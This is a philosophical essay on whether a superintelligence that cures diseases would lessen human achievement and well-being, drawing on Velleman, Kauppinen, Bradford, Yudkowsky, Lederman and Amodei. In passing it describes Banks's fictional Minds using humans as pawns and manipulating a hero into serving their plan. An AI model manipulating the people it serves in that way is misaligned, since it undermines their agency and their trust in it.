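The best support for wanting people to do some of the work themselves comes from philosophers of well-being, several of whom think a success benefits a person less when it owes little to anything that person did. If they are right, a researcher could be worse off if a machine cures the disease she has worked on than if she and her colleagues had cured it, even if she never felt the difference.

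### The politician and the lottery ticket

In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher David Velleman denies that the value of a life is the sum of how well the person fares at each moment. He compares two lives. One starts with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and ends with success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then goes through disasters in midlife to a miserable old age. We can imagine that every good year in one matches an equally good year in the other, so the totals are the same. Velleman thinks most people would still call the rising life better, meaning better for the person who lives it rather than better to read about.

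He adds that nobody who reads about a happy childhood in the opening chapters of a biography thinks those fifteen good years limit how bad the subject's life can be overall, as they would if only the total counted.

Velleman doesn't think good things are worth more simply because they come late. Michael Slote, whose work he builds on, had compared a politician who reaches office after years out of power with one who succeeds young and never regains power. Velleman imagines asking a politician who knows nothing about his own life whether he would prefer his ten years of success in his thirties or his fifties. He suspects the man would be indifferent. The man would begin to care once he learned that the later decade completed a slow climb and the earlier one came just before a collapse.

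Velleman then varies the ending so that, after years of toil, the politician either wins an election or wins the lottery and retires young. Velleman thinks these endings would add different amounts to the value of his life, even if both made him equally well off from day to day. The election would be a reward he had earned and would show that his struggles had been a good investment, whereas the lottery win would be "a windfall in relation to which his struggles were superfluous".

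Velleman makes the same point about marriage. In one life, ten unhappy years end in divorce and a happy second marriage follows at once. In another, the same ten unhappy years lead to happiness with the same partner. Velleman prefers the second life, and considers whether this is only because it fulfils more desires, since the person wanted the first marriage to work. So he supposes that the person wanted just as strongly to start afresh with someone else, but never acted on that desire. Each ending now fulfils one desire and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the one in which the person's effort succeeded.

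*The Narrative Calculus* (Kauppinen 2014) retells a similar case from Simon Keller. Bill and Steve each set out to write and publish a novel. Bill succeeds, and gains self-esteem and public attention. Steve never finishes his novel, but he wins the lottery, enjoys the same benefits as Bill and forgets about the book. Keller thinks Bill has the better life, because his is a story of hard work that led to success.

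These cases are less like a cure by AI than they first seem. Steve and the politician who never reaches office both fail at what they set out to do and get something else instead. A researcher who has spent thirty years on Alzheimer's wants people to stop getting it, and would get that outcome if a machine cured the disease. Portmore's *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* (2007) has a closer parallel. A man starts a company to get rich, and it goes bankrupt. Then a rich uncle dies and leaves him millions. He has the wealth he was striving for, but he hasn't achieved it.

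Kauppinen alters Keller's story in the same way. He supposes that both novelists wanted fame and self-esteem, and that Steve got them by chance. He still thinks Bill's story is better, but he can no longer say that Steve failed to get what he wanted, so the difference has to lie entirely in how the two men succeeded. That difference seems smaller, and it may be smaller still for the researcher, because she presumably wanted the cure for her patients, whereas Steve wanted fame for himself.

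### Rice and rain

Kauppinen tries to work out what makes one life story better than another for the person living it. He proposes a formula, the Narrative Calculus:

narrative value of an event = its contribution to the person's goals × the value of those goals × the degree to which the person's actions make success deserved

The contribution can be positive or negative, and the person may take up the goal only later. The value of the goal matters because someone who succeeded in counting blades of grass would not have a very good life story. For Kauppinen, people deserve success when they have used the capacities that make them agents, such as intelligence and self-control. Desert in this sense is not moral merit, nor is it simply a measure of effort, because a lot of effort is stupid. He calculates the narrative value of a whole life by adding up the values of its events. He offers this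 only as a heuristic, since nobody has a procedure for assigning the numbers, and he thinks other factors almost certainly matter too.

His main illustration compares two rice farmers. One works day and night on a paddy to have enough to eat in winter. The other only puts out a sack of grain. Ducks happen to spread it, a neighbour's cows fertilise it, and the rain waters it while the farmer is off with the neighbour's spouse.

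In this example, which uses invented numbers, food for the winter has a value of 5 for each farmer, and the contributions of everything that produces a full crop add up to 10. In an ordinary year, the rain contributes 4 of the 10, and the desert scores are 0.9 for the hard worker and 0.1 for the idler. In a lucky year, a late storm saves a nearly dead crop, so the rain contributes 8 and the hard worker's desert score falls to 0.4.

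| | Rain | Everything else | Whole crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard worker, ordinary year | 4 × 5 × 0.9 = 18 | 6 × 5 × 0.9 = 27 | 45 |
| Idler, ordinary year | 4 × 5 × 0.1 = 2 | 6 × 5 × 0.1 = 3 | 5 |
| Hard worker, lucky year | 8 × 5 × 0.4 = 16 | 2 × 5 × 0.4 = 4 | 20 |

In the ordinary year, the same rain is worth nine times as much to the farmer who worked. Kauppinen accepts this, and says that when rain saves both crops, it means more to the farmer who worked harder. But he also holds that the more a success depends on luck, the less anyone deserves it. In the lucky year, the hard worker has as much rice as before but less than half the narrative value.

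If AI cured a disease after a century of human research, the cure would be a windfall that meant more to a scientist who had given her career to the disease than to someone who had never thought about it. Yet if the AI did nearly everything, she would deserve little of the success. Her work would still count for something if the AI had learned from her papers and used them, because it would have contributed to the cure. If the AI didn't need them, her work would count for nothing, however deserving she was, unless it had helped her with some other goal.

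The comparison also depends on the value of the goal. Suppose a winter's food is worth 5 and ending a disease is worth 500. If human research contributed 2 of the 10 units and the researchers' desert score was 0.2, the research alone would score 200, more than four times the hard worker's best crop. The whole story, including the machine's part, would score 1,000. But a cure the researchers found by themselves, with a desert score of 0.9, would score 4,500. A small part in a great success can therefore be worth more than a fully earned modest success, and still be worth much less than what the researchers might have achieved alone.

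However, the formula never makes a windfall harmful. A low desert score brings the value of a helpful event close to zero, but only events that hinder a goal have negative value. A researcher who would never have found the cure therefore loses nothing when the machine finds it. She may even benefit if this happens after her death. Kauppinen thinks that when people's goals are achieved after they die, this raises their well-being during the years they worked towards them, because it turns out they weren't wasting their time. A chemist who died in 1950 could benefit this way if a machine built on his notebooks.

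For patients, the formula gives a much better result. Most of them have done nothing to cure their disease, but they have other goals, and illness gets in the way. Kauppinen mentions someone who is trying to rescue mountain gorillas in the Congo and catches a tropical disease. For that person a cure would be rain on a well-tended field. It would help her towards a valuable goal that she had worked for, and she would deserve to save the gorillas just as much whether a machine or a hospital laboratory had found the drug. (A machine that saved the gorillas as well would be another matter.)

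Some people also seem to gain from changes they did nothing to bring about. Elizabeth Harman suggested to Kauppinen a comparison between two gay men, neither of whom does anything to change how gay people are treated. One lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance, and the other through the reverse. Kauppinen agrees that the first life is preferable, and guesses that when people identify with a group, its successes become part of their own stories. If so, patients might share in medical researchers' success. They could hardly share in a success that no group of people had earned, although whether humanity has such a story is a further question.

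### What an achievement requires

Gwen Bradford gives a different account of what the researcher loses. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she defines an achievement as a difficult process, competently carried out, that culminates in a product. The product needn't be worth anything. Being on top of a mountain has no value in itself, but Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay achieved something great when they climbed Everest, and wouldn't have if they had taken a helicopter. She thinks achievements are good because they exercise two characteristically human capacities, reason and the will.

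This suggests that if a machine solved the problem, the researcher would lack only the achievement. She would still have spent thirty years thinking hard about something difficult. Portmore points out that anyone who values the exercise of human capacities can count such work as good for a person whether or not it succeeds.

To achieve something, a person must also have caused the result competently. As Oliva explains Bradford's condition, she must bring about the outcome and have justified true beliefs about how her actions do so. Joan, who stood on her head to protest against a parking ban, fails because the politician abolished the ban for his own reasons. If he had abolished it because he was tired of seeing her upside down, she would have met at least the causal part of the condition.

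Luck can also spoil an achievement when the person does act to bring about the outcome. In *Gwen Bradford, Achievement*, a review of Bradford's book, Hassan (2015) describes an archer who shoots badly but hits the bull's-eye because the wind blows the arrow back on course. He contrasts this with a well-trained team that wins partly because its opponents make mistakes, since the team needed skill to take advantage of its luck.

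Much of medicine is hard to place between the archer and the team. Bradford counts the development of penicillin as a real achievement that involved a lot of luck. Portmore calls Alexander Fleming's discovery a windfall, because it happened only after he failed to protect his bacterial cultures from mould. They may be talking about different parts of the story, since turning the mould into a drug took further work. Even so, their disagreement shows why it is a mistake to compare a lucky cure from a machine with an imaginary human cure that involves no luck.

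Suppose a doctor asks a superintelligence to cure Alzheimer's, and it does. Bradford measures competence by how many of the possible justified true beliefs about a causal process a person has, and gives more weight to beliefs that cover more of the process. The doctor would score badly because she would know almost nothing about what happened between her request and the drug.

Von Kriegstein argues in *Succeeding Competently* (2019) that this is the wrong measure. In an example from Bradford, Rudy drives well but believes his car runs on AA batteries. Bradford thinks Rudy would be a more competent driver if he knew how the engine worked, and von Kriegstein disagrees. He adds that Rudy's friend Ben might know everything about cars and roads and still be unable to drive, because he has never been in a car. In von Kriegstein's view, people succeed competently only if their actions make success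 likely and they take those actions for that reason. The doctor could meet this condition. If the machine is reliable, asking it makes a cure likely, and that is why she asks.

Even so, few people would call the cure her achievement, because asking for it was easy. The machine removes the difficulty of finding a cure, at least for its users.

People could put the difficulty back by refusing to use the machine, but that might not restore what they had lost. In one of Bradford's examples, Smith and Jones write equally good novels, but Jones writes his while depressed, after his house burned down, his dog died and his wife left him. Bradford thinks Jones's achievement is in some ways the better one. Hassan doubts that all difficulties count equally, since weightlifters make their task harder by adding weight to the bar, not by cutting off their fingers.

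A researcher's aim determines whether refusing a finished cure is a worthwhile challenge or just a handicap. If she wants to solve a puzzle by human thought alone, an AI's cure is no more use to her than a helicopter is to a climber. But if she wants to make patients well, refusing it only makes that harder. Bradford's view of difficulty is compatible with this answer. She accepts that washing clothes with a washboard would be an achievement, but thinks people still shouldn't do their laundry that way, partly because they have more reason to pursue more valuable achievements. She also says that obligations to others often give people stronger reasons than the value of achievement does.

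Portmore thinks sacrifice is the important factor. He imagines three men who want the same thing equally badly. Abe believes he can get it by pressing a button on his TV remote once. Bert believes he must press his for at least an hour a day for a year. Carl has to do the same with a stiffer button, and gets twice as many small aches and pains. Portmore judges that Carl has the most to gain from success, although pressing a button is never difficult. He concludes that people benefit more from achieving a goal the more they have given up for it, and that it is good for them in itself when their sacrifices were not for nothing.

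Some medical researchers have given up years of evenings with their children, and some volunteers have put up with painful side effects in trials of drugs that failed. If a machine found a cure without using anything learned from this research, their sacrifices would have contributed nothing to it. That loss would fall mostly on people who had made sacrifices before the cure was found. People who started their careers afterward would instead lose the chance of a great achievement, but they might find other difficult things to do.

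### Hidden pleasures and hidden lessons

The argument so far depends on comparing lives that contain equal amounts of momentary well-being. Fred Feldman, a hedonist, suspects that people don't imagine these lives as equal. According to Kauppinen, Feldman thinks we may tacitly give the person with the rising life some extra pleasure from watching things improve. (Separately, he suggests that we may be admiring a sort of beauty in the life.) Readers of Keller's story may also be imagining unequal lives. They are told that Steve enjoys everything Bill enjoys, but they may still picture a bored lottery winner with a half-finished novel.

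They may also assume that someone learned from the struggles. Kauppinen thinks people prefer the politician who rises partly because they think his early failures helped him to succeed later or led him to better goals. This doesn't worry Kauppinen, because in his formula such help is what gives the early years their value. Velleman goes further and argues that it matters where a lesson comes from. In his view, a person who learns from a misfortune redeems it, whereas one who suffers the same misfortune and then reads an encyclopaedia merely offsets it. But a reader who prefers the first life may simply believe that people learn more important things from misfortunes than from encyclopaedias.

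Velleman answers this kind of suspicion by saying that people don't actually believe the best retirement is happier than the best childhood. He says that if asked why they preferred the rising life, they would answer that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. This is fairly weak evidence, since people often don't know what produced their reactions. Kauppinen says he has tried to hold the amounts equal and still finds that he would want the rising life for someone he cared about.

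Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, uses a more careful method. He describes a fictional coach who goes from prison to fame, and contrasts her with the American football star O. J. Simpson, whose public life went the other way. He then supposes that Simpson never thinks about his lost fame, so the decline itself causes him no pain. Dorsey still thinks the coach's life has something good that Simpson's lacks.

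Dorsey thinks the upward slope of a life is usually a sign of something else that is good, such as the success of a long-term project, rather than good in itself. Suppose you have a wonderful Friday night watching football, drink too much and feel ill for the rest of the weekend. Or suppose you are ill on Friday from drinking on Thursday, and have the wonderful night on Sunday. The second weekend slopes upwards, but Dorsey sees no reason to prefer it. Nor does he think it matters whether someone who spends a whole life attached to a pleasure machine gets more of the pleasure early or late. If he is right, a complaint about what a sudden cure does to a researcher's life has to be about what happened to her project, not merely about the shape of her life.

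His examples don't rule out Feldman's explanation. Few people take pleasure in the fact that a weekend is improving, and the people on the pleasure machines get only the sensations the machines produce. A hedonist would therefore expect the preference for a rising shape to disappear in these cases.

Dorsey also gives an example of undeserved success, in which a person stumbles into a theatre full of college athletes and happens to win the Heisman Trophy, the prize for the best player in college football. Dorsey says the moment of winning would not be as good for this person as for a player who had spent years working for it. Here he disagrees with Velleman, who thinks that what happens at other times can change the value of a whole life but not how well someone is doing at a given moment. Dorsey admits that both views could rank lives in the same order.

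Most people would probably agree with him about the trophy, but the example doesn't carry over to cures. A trophy is supposed to recognize excellence, so giving one to an accidental winner is close to a mistake, whereas a drug works just as well no matter who discovered it.

These authors all rely mainly on their own reactions to examples and on the reactions they expect from readers. Fuhrer and Cova (2022), in *What makes a life meaningful*, studied ordinary people's views and found that people see more meaning in the lives of those who are successful, competent and engaged in valuable goals, and that the order of events and the coherence of the whole also make a difference. This gives some support to the idea that stories matter to people. But a life can be meaningful without being good for the person who lives it, and the study didn't compare an earned success with an equal one that came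 by luck, so the claim that a windfall does less for a person still rests on intuitions about examples.

### Should anyone choose the better story?

Suppose the intuitions are sound. A person who wanted to refuse the machine's cures could then appeal to Velleman's further claim that there may be some bad turns in a life's story that no amount of momentary well-being could make up for. If having her life's work made superfluous were such a turn, a researcher might have a self-interested reason to prefer a slower cure, however happy the fast one would make her. But Velleman's claim is tentative, and it concerns a person who trades her own good days for a better life story. With a slower cure, patients would also lose good days for the sake of the researcher's story.

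Even for the researcher alone, it isn't clear that past effort should guide her choice. Kauppinen discusses a challenge from the philosopher Ben Bradley. In the example, Don has been married to Betty for twenty years, and after many struggles they are fairly happy. He would be somewhat happier from now on if he left her for Megan. If he stays, his past struggles will have contributed to his later happiness, and his life as a whole may be better. Bradley asks why Don should care about that, and sees nothing imprudent in choosing the best future available.

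Kauppinen answers by imagining a Martin Luther King who, in 1966, sells his name to advertisers and opens a civil-rights theme park with segregated facilities. His last three years are somewhat more comfortable than the real King's, but he damages the cause he worked for. Kauppinen thinks this King would have been well advised, for his own sake, not to do it. Kauppinen also allows people to decide, to some extent, how much weight to give their whole lives relative to their futures.

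The example persuasively shows that past work can be worth protecting. But the imaginary King spoils his earlier work by setting back its goal, racial equality. A researcher who accepted the machine's cure would be helping to achieve the goal of her work.

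## Would a benevolent superintelligence take the leading role from humans?

A researcher can be glad that a machine has reached her goal and still mind that humans no longer reach such goals themselves. The closest existing statement of this complaint is Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Amputation of Destiny* (29 December 2008). It is part of a series on what would make a distant future worth living in, which he wrote partly for people who can't imagine any future they would enjoy.

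### An extra lion

Yudkowsky's main example is the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. The Culture has no money, because it can produce almost anything people ask for. Its citizens are healthy and beautiful, have glands that release pleasant drugs on command, and generally live for about four hundred years before choosing to die. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the largest ships and the places where most people live. The Minds are kind, though they sometimes use humans as pawns. Banks writes that the Culture can satisfy every desire from within itself except "the urge not to feel useless", so it sends agents out to improve less advanced civilisations.

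Yudkowsky finds several things wrong with this life. People who want something ask a Mind, which provides it and never tells them to work it out for themselves. They play very complicated games, but nothing lasting depends on who wins. They don't seem to get any cleverer over four centuries. But his main complaint is about the Minds themselves, which he explains with a children's book.

In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children arrive in Narnia, which a witch has kept in winter for a hundred years. The lion Aslan returns and defeats her. He had gathered an army before the children reached him, and Yudkowsky sees no obvious reason why Aslan needed the children. Yudkowsky says that "this story has an extra lion" and that the plot would make far more sense if the children had led the army themselves.

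This is slightly unfair to Lewis. Two of the children, Peter and Edmund, hold off the witch's forces until Aslan arrives, and Edmund breaks the wand she uses to turn her enemies to stone. But Aslan still decides the battle. Doctors who kept their patients alive until a machine's cure arrived would be in much the same position as Peter and Edmund. Their work would have mattered a great deal to those patients, but the machine's cure would have ended the disease.

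Yudkowsky then asks readers who would like to live in the Culture whether they wouldn't rather have the same technology, health, wealth and freedom without any Minds in the leading role. He imagines one of them objecting that nobody could remove the Minds and keep everything else, and replies that in that case the Minds are a necessary evil, "a price to be paid".

The question suits the deus ex machina objection, because calling a solution "worse in one respect" means that something is lost. By holding the quality of life fixed, Yudkowsky can find out whether people think there is a loss, but not how much the loss matters to them. Someone who only just prefers the Culture without Minds gives the same answer as someone who would accept almost any other loss to be rid of them. People deciding whether to accept the week-long cure also wouldn't have the option of the same quality of life without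 the machine, because they would have the diseases for another fifty years.

Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about the answer. One welcomed new superintelligences because they would add diversity. Asked whether humans should stay the main characters, the same reader wrote, "I do not care, as long as story continues", and added, "I will not be the main character of the story anyway". Another, who hadn't read the novels, asked to be sent to the Culture. A third thought he was treating every goal as something to achieve in person, and pointed out that when a tap breaks, people call a plumber without worrying about their self-reliance.

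A commenter called Robin complained that the post simply stated Yudkowsky's intuitions, which seemed to differ from most people's. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know how to argue about such basic preferences other than by describing cases that bring them out. That is a reasonable defence of his method, but it leaves him with little to say to readers who consider the same case and feel no loss. A few blog comments aren't a survey, but they show that even people with a strong interest in superintelligence can answer the question the other way.

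### A rescuer that isn't a person

Yudkowsky's post objects to putting new and far superior persons on the "same playing field" as the people now alive, who "need to be needed". He denies his imaginary critics' charge that he wants to ban or imprison every mind greater than a human one. He thinks existence is so large that it already contains vast numbers of such minds, so their mere existence can't harm anybody. He also wants people to grow into Minds themselves, at whatever pace keeps their lives good.

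He especially objects to one programmer making that choice for everyone. If he created a sentient superintelligence on his own authority, he says, he would "amputate someone else's destiny". He would therefore prefer the first superintelligence to be non-sentient, a very powerful system for achieving goals that has no experiences and isn't a person. (He exempts people in urgent need of rescue, whom he thinks others should save as fast as possible.)

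One reader pointed out that if people were allowed to grow, somebody among billions of humans would want to become a Mind immediately, and that person could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. Yudkowsky suggested that a controlling system could either separate people who grew too fast from everyone else or make time pass more slowly for them. The difficulty is more serious than his answer implies. If one person became a Mind and cured every disease within a week, humanity could say that one of its own had done it, but the other eight billion people would have contributed no more than if the Mind had been built.

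A non-sentient machine would avoid the problem of superior persons, because something with no experiences can't be a character in the story, let alone the main one. The deus ex machina objection would still apply. A lottery win isn't a person either, yet it makes the struggles of Velleman's politician superfluous. Similarly, a machine that cured Alzheimer's without using a researcher's work would make her years of research on the disease superfluous, whether or not it was sentient.

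Yudkowsky also seems to care about this kind of loss. He asks whether existing humans should grow up and decide for themselves what sort of galaxy to create, or whether a non-sentient superintelligence should "exercise that decision on our behalf". He clearly prefers the first option, even though the machine in the second is not a person. So he wants humans to decide the future, and he also wants no higher beings above them. Someone could easily want one of these without the other.

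Immanuel Kant set a stricter standard in *Idea for a Universal History* (1784). His third proposition is that nature has willed humans to produce entirely by themselves everything beyond the mechanical ordering of their animal lives, and to enjoy only the happiness or perfection they obtain through their own reason, free from instinct. Happiness given by a non-sentient machine would fail this standard, as would happiness given by a god. But Kant was contrasting human reason with instinct, not with a more powerful reasoner, and he relied on the idea that nature has a purpose for humanity. A modern objector would have to defend that idea or make the argument without it.

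### Lederman's dread

Harvey Lederman, of the University of Texas at Austin, writes about the same loss from his own working life in a 2025 essay on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. He says that about once a week since the release of ChatGPT, he has had a fit of dread at the thought that everyone will someday lose their job. He spends most of the essay trying to work out exactly what he dreads and whether he is right to dread it.

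Lederman thinks being first to a discovery doesn't matter in itself, but he finds the loss of service to others harder to set aside. He quotes *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the modern use of the word "robot". In it, the manager of a robot factory promises an end to poverty and drudgery, and his engineer replies that there was "something good in service". On Lederman's reading, Karl Marx went further in his 1844 notebooks. Marx thought people fully realised their nature only by working to meet one another's needs, so the end of needed work would in a sense be the end of humanity.

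Lederman calls such laments "misplaced machismo". He thinks he and Marx may be mistaking their upbringing for a basic human value, and he observes that most work is bad. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, who had quit a factory job in Sichuan and cycled to Tibet, wrote a post praising "lying flat", and many overworked young Chinese people agreed.

Neither point weakens the objection much. Lederman learned from his upbringing to value useful work, but that doesn't show he is mistaken, since people also learn from their upbringing that cruelty is wrong. Luo was tired of jobs that left him no time for himself. His post is good evidence that many people would be happy to see factory shifts disappear, but it has little bearing on whether it matters who ends malaria.

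Another of Lederman's examples is closer to medical research. William Shanks, a British mathematician, calculated π by hand to 707 digits in 1873, but made a mistake at the 527th. He later spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers up to 110,000, which a machine could produce in a day by the 1940s. Lederman feels sad about Shanks, but doesn't grieve for calculation by hand.

Shanks was luckier than some of today's researchers might be. For about sixty years, until a machine could produce his table, anyone who wanted it needed him or someone equally patient. A researcher who is halfway to a cure when a superintelligence finds it would never have a period when others needed their work.

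The core of Lederman's dread is a fear he shares with Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that even a gentle superintelligence would be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches". Lederman says he isn't "in any way a star player on the team" and that he works in a small backwater. But he understands enough of what the best scientists and artists are doing to feel part of a joint human effort. In a future run by machines, he expects to understand too little to feel part of anything so large.

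This loss is different from losing the lead, which Lederman never had, and it depends on how the machines behave. If a superintelligence published its cures with explanations any doctor could follow, people might understand medicine better than they do now. They would then be like sports fans who know the game well. Fans say "we won" when a team they regard as theirs wins, even though they didn't play, but it is hard to know whether people would ever regard a superintelligence as theirs.

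Lederman finds several things that could fill the gap. He takes the idea of "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles" from the philosopher Bernard Suits, and it covers both chess and expeditions to the South Pole. He adds shaping one's own character, which no machine can do for anyone, and understanding important truths that someone else has already found. None of this consoles him much, because he was trained "to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it".

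In a reply to comments on the essay, he says that one of his aims was to show that many people's hostility to even the best future is "personal grief rather than well-founded belief" that it would be worse. He must mean worse overall, since he also says everyone should accept that something would be lost if work were no longer needed. On this reading, he agrees with the objection's conclusion but thinks people greatly exaggerate its importance.

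### Authors and audience

In his 2026 blog post *Does meaning require authorship?*, Théophile Gervet fears that if AI takes the leading role, people will still have things to do, but what they do "will stop mattering". He admires Amodei for accepting that a sufficiently capable AI would itself drive science, technology and the economy. He says that other optimists tacitly assume, as he once did, that humans will stay in charge. He ends with the philosopher Hannah Arendt's 1958 warning that the modern age might end in sterile passivity.

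Gervet mentions a doctor who wants to save lives and a teacher who wants to shape the next generation. A superintelligence would threaten the doctor's ambition much more, because doctors could keep their influence over a curable disease only if people stayed ill. Lederman discusses a suggestion by Nick Bostrom that loving parents might one day leave child-rearing to robots, because a robot would never snap at a child. He isn't sure Bostrom is right, since the needs involved are often small, and the value of people helping each other might outweigh their doing it less well than robots would. Parents and teachers could therefore keep much of their influence by choosing to, and the children might be glad of it.

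In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei says he has no clear answers to the question of meaning, but he thinks it is "very likely a mistake" to believe that a task is meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to bother them. Amodei might spend a day trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain, and he doesn't much care that other people are faster. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people who want a sense of accomplishment could still spend years on a difficult project, as they do now when they start companies or try to become film actors. He also compares people who worry about this today to hunter-gatherers, who might have thought a life without hunting had no purpose.

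These are good reasons not to despair when an AI could do something better than people can. They apply much less to a rescue, in which the AI has already done it. People can still cycle up a mountain after a faster cyclist has climbed it, but they can't cure a disease that someone else has already cured.

A scene in Banks's novel *Look to Windward* fits Amodei's side of this distinction. As one of Yudkowsky's readers recalls it, a famous composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his, and the Mind says that it could, but that this takes nothing away from his achievement. That seems right about symphonies, since the world can use another good one even if a Mind has written a thousand. It doesn't apply to curing a disease, because once nobody has the disease, finding a second cure is only an exercise.

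Amodei's claim about relationships is a better answer to the objection, because it applies even after the cures have arrived. If most of the meaning in people's lives comes from family and friends, nearly everyone would lose little by having no part in ending disease. Patients who recover would also have more years with the people they love. Still, there would be some loss, and the end of Amodei's essay suggests that he feels the attraction of taking part. He expects people watching the defeat of disease and poverty to be moved to tears, and he closes by telling readers that they can "play some small role in making it real".

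Amodei also praises the Culture, citing *The Player of Games*, the novel that Yudkowsky recommends to newcomers. Its hero, a Culture citizen, travels to a cruel empire and beats the emperor at the game the empire uses to choose its rulers. Amodei takes the victory as a sign that the Culture's values are a winning strategy. In the novel, however, the Culture's machines have manoeuvred the hero into going because they want to bring the empire down. He plays brilliantly and his moves decide the result, but the machines made the plan. Readers can fairly ask whether he shapes these events or only plays a part in them, and the same question applies to humans who work alongside a superintelligence.

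In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeats that human purpose doesn't depend on being the best in the world at something, and says people can find it over very long periods "through stories and projects that they love". He thinks society has to stop tying self-worth to economic value, and that it might handle the change badly. He also worries about people whom an AI watches constantly and tells exactly what to do and say. Such a life might be "good", in his quotation marks, and still lack freedom or "any pride of accomplishment". He evidently thinks a person can lose something by following someone else's instructions, even when things turn out well.

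*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports Amodei's most recent statement, on 25 November, in which he replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted this. He rejects an AI that governs society but supports, in some cases, an AI that completes a particular task from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug, partly because it could save lives. He would slow or stop this second use where it threatened severe job losses or let AI build its own successors without adequate supervision.

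On this view, people keep the decisions and hand over some of the work. That would answer anyone who fears being ruled, but deciding to end disease has never been the difficult part, because almost everybody has always been in favour of it. If humans contributed only the decision, their contribution would have taken no skill and very little courage.

### Rank and influence

This debate conflates two kinds of loss. Humans lose rank when something else becomes better than them at what they do, and they lose causal influence when results no longer come about through what they do. Lee Sedol, a champion Go player, lost rank when a Google program beat him in 2016. He later said that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Lederman sympathises, but notes that chess has been more popular than ever since computers overtook the best players, and that nobody gave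 up the high jump because of aeroplanes. A commenter replied that spectators want to see a human jump, whereas people usually want only the finished product of intellectual work. This is true of patients, who want the treatment that medical research produces.

A superintelligence could take away humans' rank without taking their influence, or the reverse. Suppose it proved theorems and composed music better than anyone alive, but refused to work on medicine. Humans would have lost their rank, but they would still end disease by their own efforts in fifty years, and the objection wouldn't apply. Now suppose, as before, that the machine cures everything in a week and shuts itself down. Humans are again the most intelligent beings around, but they have lost their chance to end disease. The objection applies fully here, so it depends on humans losing influence, whether or not they lose rank.

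Lederman's case of Fleming and the alien supports the same conclusion, since Fleming loses only his claim to have been first. If the alien had also cured the patients, Fleming would have had nobody to save.

Some proposed remedies address the loss of status rather than the loss of real influence. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, one reader suggests creating large numbers of new people who care little about status, so that everyone alive today can be impressive in some community, and having superintelligences stage adventures in which each person is the hero. This might work very well for people who miss being admired, but it would do nothing for those who want their actions to matter outside the adventure. Yudkowsky had already dismissed the idea of giving humans "cute little roles" that any Mind could do better in a flash.

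His reason mixes the two losses again. A role isn't pointless merely because someone else could fill it better. If a swimmer pulls her friend out of a lake while a lifeguard watches, she has saved him, even though he was in less danger because the lifeguard would have stepped in. Likewise, human researchers who cured a disease while a superintelligence stood by would really have cured it. But a benevolent lifeguard would soon help a struggling swimmer, and a benevolent superintelligence would have the same reason to help with diseases that researchers have struggled to cure for centuries.

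The reader who cared only that the story continued might reply that most people already have no influence on the end of disease. That is largely true. A bus driver in Lyon doesn't shape medical history now, and a superintelligence wouldn't change that. If he loses anything, he loses it as a member of a group whose researchers would otherwise have succeeded, much as Lederman values belonging to a team without being its star. In that case, only people who identify with the group would lose something, and many patients may never have thought about it.

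Yudkowsky's test question can't settle whether people are bothered by this loss, because the Minds in his example are both superior to humans and in charge of nearly everything. A different case is a world with no Minds, where plants that cure every disease grow wild on every hillside and nobody has to do medical research. Someone who dislikes the Culture but would happily live in this world was objecting to the Minds' rank above humans. The deus ex machina objection depends on there being people who would feel that something was missing in both worlds.

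Some human problems are already solved without humans in the leading role. Most people recover from colds because of an immune system that no human designed, and hardly anyone wishes that doctors had to cure every cold to make the history of medicine more impressive. A defender of the objection can answer that people have spent centuries trying to cure cancer, whereas nobody spent centuries trying to do what the immune system was already doing. But then the loss lies in the wasted effort, not in losing the leading role, and there would be little to regret if a machine cured a rare disease that no one had seriously tried to treat.

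## Is an AI built by humans an outside rescuer?

The natural reply to the claim that a superintelligence would be an outsider is that, unlike the immune system, it would be a human creation. People would have designed it, trained it on human writing and given it a human goal, so if it ended disease, the solution would have come from within the human story.

The best evidence for this reply comes from mathematics, where AI settled several famous problems in 2026. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) calls AI "itself largely a product of mathematics". Henry Wilton, a mathematician who wrote in to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complains that OpenAI's models learned to reason by copying reasoning that mathematicians had given away for free. He is objecting to an injustice, but if he is right about where the reasoning came from,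 a proof by such a model depends heavily on human work.

Even so, people who create something don't achieve everything it goes on to do. Suppose a woman's daughter grows up to cure malaria. The mother raised her, paid for her education and begged her to work on the disease. Nobody would say that the mother cured malaria, and she would fail Bradford's condition for achievement, since she had almost no idea how the cure came about. The few companies that build the most powerful AI systems are like the mother, and everyone else is more like a neighbour who once lent the daughter some books.

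Someone who thinks the AI's success would be ours can argue that an AI is a tool, and that people get credit for what they discover with tools. Galileo discovered the moons of Jupiter, although he needed a telescope to see them. But Galileo chose where to point it, noticed that the specks of light moved from night to night, and worked out why. A superintelligence would do nearly all of that itself, so people who only asked it for the answer would not be the discoverers, even if it were a tool.

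The mother's case shows that a rescuer can be an outsider in two ways. If she has malaria, her daughter's cure comes from outside her own efforts but not from outside her family's history. An AI's cure could likewise come from within human history without being a human achievement. The objection is about efforts, so the fact that humans built the AI weakens the objection but doesn't refute it.

### How far outside?

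Whether a rescue comes from outside is better treated as a matter of degree. The relevant factors seem to be who built the rescuer, whose earlier work the solution uses, and whether the result still depends on what people choose. A crate of medicines from space would count as outside help on all three, and a cure from a hospital laboratory on none. An AI's cure could fall almost anywhere in between.

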